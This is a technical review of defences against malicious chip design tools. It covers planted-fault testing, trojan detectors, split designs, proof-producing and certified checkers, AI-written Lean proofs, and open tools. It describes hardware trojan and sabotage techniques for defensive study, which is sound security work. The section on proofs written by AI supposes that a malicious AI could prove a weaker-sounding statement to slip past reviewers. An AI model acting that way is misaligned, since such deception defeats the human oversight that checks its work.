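### Testing the checker with planted faults

A design house can also test a checker by giving it a fault that it should find. For model checkers, Basu and colleagues suggest that the verification team add a small circuit that breaks a rule only in the last clock cycle the tool should examine. If the tool reports no problem, the team stops using it.

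Engineers can test other checkers the same way, by swapping two gates in a copy of a netlist, adding a rare trigger, or removing a connection from a layout, and seeing whether the tool reports the change. If a bad checker hid 10% of all differences at random, 50 planted faults would have a 99.5% chance of exposing it.

A careful attacker could make the checker ignore differences only in gates that carry a secret mark, or only in one company's design. The checker would then still report every planted fault correctly, so planting faults is a good way to catch crude sabotage but a poor way to catch a targeted attack.

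They are probably most useful for finding mistakes in the design house's own settings. An engineer can change an unspecified value, or add a trojan that works only in test mode, and see whether the current script lets it through, which is worth knowing even if nobody is malicious.

The team should use realistic files, because a malicious tool could work correctly whenever a file name contains "test". It should also keep the altered copies well away from the real design.

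### Controlling releases and machines

Design houses can also make it harder for an intruder to get a corrupted tool into use by checking the supplier's digital signature, which shows whether a file has changed since the supplier signed it. This catches downloads altered in transit, but not code that an intruder in the supplier's build system added before the file was signed, as happened in the SolarWinds attack.

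An intruder may also alter the copy sent to one customer. Design houses could detect this by comparing fingerprints, short codes that a program calculates from a file and that change if the file does. If two companies have the same release but different fingerprints, one of them should ask the supplier why. The comparison would work only if the supplier sends identical files to everyone, and it wouldn't expose a corrupted release that all customers received.

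Freezing a release means using the same version for a whole project and keeping a copy. This limits how many new programs can enter the project and lets engineers repeat a suspicious run years later. Waiting before adopting a new release may also help. A customer who waited four months before installing anything released during the 2015 break-in at Synopsys would have heard about the break-in before installing it.

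Staying on an old release leaves its bugs unfixed, including ones that a malicious design file could exploit. A reasonable compromise is to install urgent fixes and then rerun the independent checks.

Running tools on machines without an internet connection protects against leaks and stops an outsider from sending instructions to a corrupted tool, but it doesn't protect against a tool that already contains everything it needs to alter a design. Tools like those in the Purdue study, which made no network connections, should be easy to run offline. This is harder with AI agents that depend on a model in someone else's data center.

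### Searching for suspicious logic

Equivalence checking needs a trusted version of the design to compare against. Other methods search a single design for logic that looks like a trojan. Basu and colleagues see two of these methods, UCI and FANCI, as a possible backup if a synthesis tool and its equivalence checker were both corrupt.

*Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) introduced unused circuit identification (UCI), which looks for logic that never affects anything during the design house's normal tests. The program lists pairs of signals where one feeds into the other, directly or through other logic. It then runs the tests and removes a pair as soon as the two signals have different values. For any pair left at the end, the program reports the logic between the two signals, because that logic did nothing during the tests that a plain wire wouldn't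 have done.

This is stricter than checking whether the tests run every line of code. Hicks and colleagues give an example with two control bits, in which an attack value reaches the output only if both bits are 1. Tests with the other three combinations run every line but never output the attack value. UCI still reports the circuit, because the output in those tests always equaled the normal value.

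The team hid three different trojans in the main part of the Leon3 processor, one in each of three versions. Each version had roughly 3,050 to 3,100 suspicious pairs at first. The tests supplied with the processor reduced this to between 103 and 110, and official compatibility tests reduced it further. After a few of the team's own tests, 39 pairs remained in two versions and 46 in the third. UCI found all three trojans, and each list contained 38 false alarms. An engineer could easily review 38 pairs, but this was one small processor core.

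Attackers can also design trojans that evade UCI. Basu and colleagues cite later work in which researchers built malicious circuits that UCI didn't detect. Hicks and colleagues themselves warn that a trojan could escape detection by affecting only outputs that the tests don't check.

FANCI analyses the logic without needing tests. It looks for wires that could only rarely change the value of another wire, because the inputs to a rare trigger behave this way. According to Basu and colleagues, it marks between 1% and 8% of a circuit as suspicious and raises alarms even in clean circuits. In a netlist with a million gates, that would be 10,000 to 80,000 places to inspect. Neither method can find a trojan that exists only in the layout, because both read RTL or a netlist.

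A related method looks for signals that almost never switch. Hu and colleagues tested it on an AES circuit with a trojan that activates on one of 2^128 possible inputs. The trojan left 17 logic elements with a very low chance of switching, which was a useful clue. But they note that such methods can give many false alarms, and that newer trojans spread the trigger across several signals that each switch normally.

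In 2025, Cadence organised a contest to find trojans in netlists without a clean version for comparison. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, report that the top five teams cleared only 70% of the clean netlists. Their program, LoRD, cleared 19 out of 20. It also identified the trojans' gates more accurately, with an average F1 score of 0.957 against 0.886. This score, which is 1 at best, combines the share of reported gates that belong to the trojan with the share of the trojan's gates that the program reports.

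These results are impressive but provide little evidence about unknown trojans, because the contest used ten published types and LoRD has a rule for nearly every one. Several rules also depend on the names of wires in the netlist. The synthesis tool writes those names, so a malicious one could change them.

Even a 5% false alarm rate is a problem if trojans are rare. If one block in 1,000 contained a trojan and the program always found it, the program would still raise about 50 false alarms for each trojan. The true rate is also uncertain, because one mistake in 20 is consistent with a rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 25%.

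Machine-learning detectors have trouble with large designs. Popryho and colleagues trained three of them on small public circuits and then tested them on designs with up to 1.78 million nodes. One couldn't process the four largest designs. The best was only 49% to 70% accurate, and none located the exact trigger.

The same team's next detector, described in *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026), does better. It learns the usual patterns of connections in a design and ranks each node by how unusual it is. It needs no examples of trojans and can process a design with 9.87 million nodes. On average, the top 10% of its ranking contained 60% of the trojan's nodes.

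In the largest design, the top 10% contained about 987,000 nodes, including 154 of the 171 trojan nodes. An engineer inspecting one node per minute without breaks would need almost two years to check them all. Finding one trojan node may be enough to start an investigation, and in one small circuit the first trojan node ranked 34th out of 1,017. But many of the test circuits lacked the extra logic that real chips have for factory testing. This logic can look as unusual as a trojan, so engineers have to filter it out first.

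For a design house that has trustworthy RTL, equivalence checking is a much better defence against a malicious synthesis tool than the detectors are. The detectors make more sense for purchased blocks and for RTL from a high-level synthesis tool or an AI agent, where there may be no trusted version to compare with.

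## Design methods and proven or open tools that reduce the need for trust

Independent checks look for malicious changes after a tool has made them. A design house can also try to leave the tool no room to make them, require a proof with each result, or use tools whose source code it can read.

### Specifications that leave no gaps

*Synthesis of trustable ICs using untrusted CAD tools* (Potkonjak, 2010) proposed letting untrusted tools do the hard work of synthesis while the design house checks the results with very simple tools of its own. This works only if the specification leaves the untrusted tools no freedom they could use to add malicious circuitry. In the digital filter that Basu and colleagues attacked, for example, engineers could specify what every adder and multiplier does in every cycle, including cycles when it would normally be idle. A short program could then check the tool's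 output against that schedule.

An AI accelerator has large arrays of identical multipliers, so a full specification of one unit would cover thousands of copies. But engineers use design tools because they can't make every decision themselves. Even for the small Cornell sorter, nobody could have listed in advance every cell the layout tool added. A simple checker might accept any extra cell that passes its input on unchanged and reject the rest. The approach seems practical for a few sensitive blocks, but probably not for a whole accelerator.

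Dunbar and Qu showed in *Designing Trusted Embedded Systems from Finite State Machines* (2014) that an attacker can add a trojan to a state machine without significant extra hardware. They defined what makes a state machine trustworthy and used a standard collection of circuits to test a method for designing such machines.

The most direct remedy is to specify every case in the RTL. A single default rule, such as returning to state A, can cover any cases that engineers don't list individually.

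Basu and colleagues say Dunbar and Qu's countermeasure needs around 90% more hardware, which they call unrealistic for any practical design. It isn't clear what the figure covers. Elsewhere they cite the same work for the high overhead of fully specifying a state machine, so the 90% may not be the overhead of Dunbar and Qu's own method.

The figure also applies to state machines rather than whole chips. If state machines took up 3% of an accelerator, making them 90% larger would add less than 3% to the chip's area. The 3% is invented, but arithmetic units and memory fill most of such a chip, so the added area looks acceptable. However, the method closes only one kind of gap.

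### Hiding half of the design from each tool

Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, assume that the synthesis tool, the layout tool and the foundry may all be malicious. They add a circuit that checks the chip's results while it runs, and they keep the tools from working on the main design and the checking circuit together:

1. A trusted script reads the RTL and writes separate RTL for the checking circuit.
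2. The synthesis tool processes the two parts in separate runs.
3. A trusted script divides up the chip's area. The layout tool then lays out each part while the other is just an empty box.
4. A simple trusted script merges the two layouts.

For ordinary logic, the checking circuit predicts a few check bits from the inputs. Each check bit records whether a randomly chosen group of output bits should contain an odd number of 1s. The circuit then calculates the same bits from the actual outputs and raises an alarm if the two sets differ. With *r* check bits, the chance that a random error goes undetected is about 1/2^*r*, or 1 in 8 for three bits and 1 in 256 for eight.

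An attacker who knew the groups could change outputs in pairs that cancel out. Wu and colleagues therefore put programmable switches in the checking circuit and withhold the correct settings from the tools. Even if an attacker could guess each switch with 95% accuracy, the chance of getting 64 switches right would be 0.95^64, or about 4%.

| Circuit | Extra area | Extra power | Share of logic attacks detected |
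|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRISC processor, 3 check bits | 114% | 34% | 87.5% |
| OpenRISC processor, 8 check bits | 157% | 60% | 99.6% |
| Data compressor | 27% | 9% | 99.998% |
| 128-point Fourier transform | 7.4% | 7% | 99% |

The compressor result comes from a physical 65-nanometre chip, and the processor and Fourier transform results come from simulations. The attacks on the processor and the compressor were mostly random errors, so the rates are weaker evidence about a skilled attacker. Splitting the design did not measurably reduce speed or increase area, and the checking circuit accounts for all the overhead.

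The method doesn't cover trojans that leak data through a hidden radio or the chip's power consumption. It also needs clean RTL and scripts. A corrupt tool might save information from one run and use it in the other, though running the two halves on separate machines would make that harder.

Few companies would accept an accelerator with more than twice the area. The specialised checks are more promising. Wu and colleagues check a Fourier transform by multiplying the input by one list of numbers and the output by a matching list, then comparing the totals. A similar check exists for matrix multiplication, which is most of what an AI accelerator does. To check that C = AB, the chip can pick a random vector *v* and test whether C*v* = A(B*v*). For 128 × 128 matrices, the standard method takes about 2.1 million multiplications and the check about 49,000, or 2.3% as many.

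Rounding complicates this, because the two sides are rarely exactly equal. Wu and colleagues have the designer set a tolerance for the Fourier transform and treat larger differences as attacks. AI chips often use low-precision numbers, so the tolerance would have to be fairly wide, and a trojan that made only small errors could go undetected. The accelerator's control logic would still need the more demanding kind of check.

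### Proofs about one netlist and proofs about a tool

*EDA Tools Trust Evaluation Through Security Property Proofs* (Jin, 2014) evaluates a synthesis tool by its output instead of its code. Jin developed a way to prove security properties of a netlist and applied it to an AES circuit generated by Synopsys Design Compiler. The abstract describes this as proving that the tool was trustworthy in generating the netlist. The result covers only one run on one circuit, so a targeted attack could still affect a different design.

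A property proof can catch a trojan that equivalence checking misses. For example, a proof that the key never affects the output would fail on a design containing Fern's key-leaking trojan. An accelerator's designers could use such proofs for the blocks that store keys or separate one customer's data from another's. For the rest of the chip, it is hard to list every property that a trojan might break.

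A more ambitious approach is to prove the tool correct for every design it accepts. Researchers write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program with a small core that checks each step. Lööw (2021) did this for Lutsig, a synthesis tool that translates a subset of Verilog into netlists for one class of FPGAs. The proof covers nearly every step down to the netlist, but not place and route or the file that configures the FPGA.

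Lutsig's last synthesis step fits the logic into the FPGA's building blocks. Lutsig has no general proof for this step and instead checks the result in every run. Checking a good arrangement is often easier than proving that a complicated program will always find one.

*Formal Verification of High-Level Synthesis* (2021) presents Vericert, which translates C into RTL and has a complete correctness proof. A proven tool is especially useful for this step because RTL is so hard to check against the original C program. Vericert's circuits were about the same size as those from an ordinary tool but roughly ten times slower, or twice as slow on programs without division. Few AI chip designers would accept even a twofold slowdown in their main arithmetic units.

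A one-time proof protects strongly against bugs and against an employee who hides a change in the source code, because the proof would then fail. It is weaker against an intruder who replaces the finished program, because the proof covers only the original. Unspecified values are also a problem, because Lutsig treats an X in the RTL as an arbitrary bit. A modified version could presumably fill it with part of a key and still satisfy the theorem.

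A tool that issues a proof that its output is correct on each run protects users even if someone replaces the program. Lööw and Myreen's *A Proof-Producing Translator for Verilog Development in HOL* describes such a tool, which turns a mathematical description of a circuit into Verilog and proves each time that the two correspond. A translator corrupted by an intruder would either fail to produce a valid proof or produce a correct translation.

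### Certificates that a small program can check

An equivalence checker already examines each run, but it is a very large program, and the design house has to trust it when it reports a "pass". A certificate records the reasoning behind that result so that a much smaller program can confirm it.

Suppose the RTL outputs a bit *a*, and the netlist passes *a* through two inverters. The checker has to show that the outputs never differ. Its certificate could have two lines:

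1. If *a* is 1, both outputs are 1, so a difference would require *a* to be 0.
2. If *a* is 0, both outputs are 0, so no difference is possible.

The proof certificate that a solver produces for a real circuit can be enormous, but each line follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. A small program can therefore check the certificate without repeating the solver's search.

Checking certificates doesn't have to take long. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* describes a specialised solver for circuit equivalence that solved three of four validation problems. It was about three times as fast as the baseline solver, whether or not certificate-checking time was included.

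Registers that have moved need another kind of certificate. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, show how a checker can issue a statement that links the registers in the two versions, such as *c* = *a* AND *b* if one register has replaced two. A small program then confirms that:

- the statement is true when the circuits start;
- if it is true in one clock cycle, it is also true in the next;
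- whenever it is true, the two circuits have the same outputs.

Hints from a synthesis tool would be harmless under this system. A false hint would fail one of the three tests.

Seufert and Scholl know of no other dedicated equivalence checker that issues certificates. Existing checkers rewrite the circuits internally and switch between several proof methods, which makes it hard to produce a single proof about the original circuits. When the checker in ABC, the logic optimizer used by Yosys, checks whether another tool moved registers correctly, it moves registers itself without issuing a certificate. Seufert and Scholl's program was competitive with ABC's checker on the open designs they tested. Certificates therefore needn't make a checker too slow to be useful, although those tests don't show how the program would perform on an AI accelerator.

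Formality or Conformal would have to record a proof for every output and for every pair of internal wires that it merged. It would also have to record how the registers correspond and save the compared circuits in a public format. Large customers could ask for this. The suppliers may resist, because the proofs take up storage and could reveal something about their methods.

Even then, a certificate would prove only that two lists of gates agree. A corrupt checker could leave a trojan out of its own copy of the netlist and issue a valid certificate for the wrong circuit. A netlist is simple enough that a design house could write its own program to read it, but RTL is much harder. Lööw explains that the current Verilog standard defines how code behaves in simulation but not how a tool should synthesize it, so each synthesis tool has its own interpretation.

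### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs takes so much labour that it has been a major obstacle to proven tools, but AI is quickly reducing that labour. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one expert directed a small group of AI agents for five weeks. The agents wrote a compiler and a processor design, along with proofs in the proof assistant Lean. They also produced more than 320,000 lines of Lean for a separate mathematics project. Lean checked the proofs, so Hickey didn't review them and concentrated on whether the statements being proved were the ones he wanted.

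This arrangement works well when proofs come from an untrusted source. A malicious AI can't get a false proof past Lean's core if the core is sound. It could still prove a statement that sounds right but means something weaker than intended, so a person has to read the statement carefully.

The proofs cover only part of the chip. A generator with a proof in Lean produced the RTL for some of the units that multiply and add. Those units account for 12.9% of the logic cells in the final layout. Another 61.9% came from RTL that the agents wrote directly, and 23.3% were cells that the layout software added to repair timing.

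Yosys equivalence checks, not Lean proofs, are used to verify that the synthesized netlist matches the RTL. Hickey reports that the three checkers in the chain gave conflicting results twice before the agents reconciled them. He submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small designs on a shared chip, and expects the finished chip in May 2027.

Other recent projects mostly prove properties of designs rather than of tools. *CircuitProver* (2026) uses AI agents and a library of reusable proofs. *Rtl2lean* (2026) translates RTL into Lean and produced 403 checked theorems about six designs. *CktFormalizer* (2026) translates Lean into RTL. It has no proof that its translation preserves the design's meaning and relies instead on equivalence checks and simulation of the RTL, as Hickey does for his netlist.

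None of these projects proves a synthesis or layout tool for advanced chips correct. Because proofs like these take so little effort, a proven RTL reader and certificate checker seem feasible. They would be a better place to start than a proven replacement for Design Compiler, because they are smaller and wouldn't affect the chip's speed.

### How far open tools reach

Open-source programs now cover every main step from RTL to layout. Yosys handles synthesis, and OpenROAD handles place and route. OpenROAD began in 2018 with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. Designers also need a process kit, the foundry's package of design rules, transistor models and other data for one manufacturing process. Most foundries provide kits only under confidentiality agreements.

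*Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest chip they know of made entirely with open tools, an open design and an open process kit. The chip can run Linux, measures 34 square millimetres and has logic and memory equivalent to 2.7 million simple gates. The foundry IHP made it in a 130-nanometre process, and it runs at 62 MHz at its normal voltage. Assuming four transistors per gate, Nvidia's Rubin processor has about 31,000 times as many transistors.

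The tools explain only part of this gap. Counting the gates on a chip's slowest path is one way to compare speed across manufacturing processes. Basilisk has 51, compared with 46 in a related chip designed with commercial tools. Sauter and colleagues got this close partly by improving Yosys. Their changes made the logic 1.6 times smaller and the clock speed after synthesis 2.3 times higher. Basilisk is small and slow by industry standards, so the gap could be wider on a large accelerator.

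The process kits are a harder barrier. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) lists open kits for 180, 130 and 55 nanometres, but Nvidia's B200 uses a 4-nanometre process. Only the foundries can close this gap. High-speed connections to memory and other chips may be an even harder barrier, because they need specialised analogue design for each process.

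Open tools have reached smaller process sizes with confidential kits than with open ones. OpenROAD's documentation counts over 600 designs sent for manufacture in two open processes, at 130 and 180 nanometres, and lists confidential kits down to 12 nanometres. UC San Diego's *Open source semiconductor chip design tool celebrates success* says that commercial foundries have received designs made with OpenROAD at sizes down to 12 nanometres. In a lecture, Kahng (2026) gives the same limit for complete designs and says that below it, down to 2 nanometres, engineers use OpenROAD only for estimates.

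An open-source chip may still depend on the big tool suppliers. Scheffler and colleagues published the RTL for Occamy, a 12-nanometre chip with 432 processor cores for scientific computing and AI, but used Synopsys's Fusion Compiler to lay it out. They are now implementing one of its main building blocks at 22 nanometres with open tools, but write that commercial tools still clearly perform better. For now, open tools can't replace commercial ones for leading AI chips.

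### Reading and rebuilding the code

The case for open tools is that anyone can inspect the code, compile it and repeat each step of a design. Sauter and colleagues argue that this would let outsiders verify a whole chip without trusting everyone in its supply chain. A design house could also compile its own copy of the tool, which removes the supplier's build and delivery system as a point of attack.

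The usual objection is that people may not read the code even when they can. Yosys is too large to review easily, and the outside libraries it loads add more code. Hashmat and colleagues count over 552 contributors, each of whom might notice suspicious code but could also insert it. A commercial supplier may well have more paid staff reviewing its code, though customers can't see how well they do it.

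Money would help with this. Google (2026) announced in August that it had joined the nonprofit OpenROAD Initiative as a principal member with a board seat. Google designs its own AI chips, so it has a reason to care whether the tools are sound.

Reproducible builds make open code more useful. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical program. This requires fixed versions of the compiler and libraries, and details such as the build date must not affect the result. If a published program doesn't match independent builds, someone may have altered it. This comparison could expose an attack like the one on SolarWinds, but not malicious code already in the source release, as in the xz attack, because every build would contain the same backdoor.

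Thompson's altered compiler could defeat this too, since everyone who used it would reproduce the same hidden change. David A. Wheeler proposed an answer called diverse double-compiling in 2005, which uses a second compiler with a different origin:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result should behave as that source code says, although its instructions may differ from the suspect program's.
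2. Use the result to compile the same source code again.
3. Have the suspect compiler compile its own source code, and compare the two outputs bit by bit.

If the two compiled versions match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless both compilers contain the same backdoor. The second compiler can have bugs, as long as they don't affect this compilation.

Yosys never compiles itself, so this method would only help verify the compiler that builds it. The method also can't compare netlists, because two good synthesis tools normally produce different gates from the same RTL, and further rounds don't remove the difference. A design house needs equivalence checking to compare them.

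Customers can't apply either method to Design Compiler or Innovus without the source code. The supplier could build each release on two separate systems and compare the results, or have an outside auditor do this and publish the fingerprint of the correct program. This would make an intruder's job much harder, but it wouldn't stop a government that compelled the supplier to cooperate or an employee who changed the source code.

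### Open tools that only check

A design house doesn't have to design a chip with open tools to benefit from them. It can keep its commercial tools and use an open program only to check the output. This demands much less of the open program:

- **Quality.** The open program doesn't have to produce a small, fast circuit.
- **Speed.** A check can run for days on the most sensitive blocks while engineers continue with other work.
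- **Certification.** An extra check doesn't need the foundry's approval.
- **Confidential data.** Equivalence checking needs to know what each gate computes, but not the foundry's design rules or transistor models.
- **Failure.** As with any checking tool, its bugs can't add faults to the chip.

An open checker still has to read the RTL correctly. Industrial designs use features of SystemVerilog, the extended form of Verilog, that Yosys long handled badly. Engineers often converted the code to simpler Verilog first, which made it longer and harder to follow. For Basilisk, Sauter and colleagues developed an add-on that lets Yosys read SystemVerilog directly. Yosys synthesized the whole chip with 7.4 gigabytes of memory, so checking a larger design block by block seems plausible.

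Open simulation is less mature. In late 2025, Scheffler and colleagues still used commercial simulators because the open ones had trouble with large designs and some gate-level models. The open simulators were improving quickly, and one of them could already run basic simulations of the team's RTL.

LVS is the hardest check to open up for advanced chips, because it needs the foundry's rules for recognising transistors in a layout. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025) uses KLayout and Netgen for LVS in IHP's open 130-nanometre process, where the rules are public. In *Lifetime-Aware Design for Item-Level Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2025), a team laid out a chip for flexible electronics entirely with open tools but needed commercial ones for LVS and design-rule checking, because the foundry's rule files didn't work with the open programs.

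Foundries could give customers confidential rule files that an open LVS program can read, without publishing their transistor models. Until they do, an open equivalence checker can confirm that the final netlist matches the RTL, but comparing that netlist with the layout will still depend on Calibre for most advanced chips.
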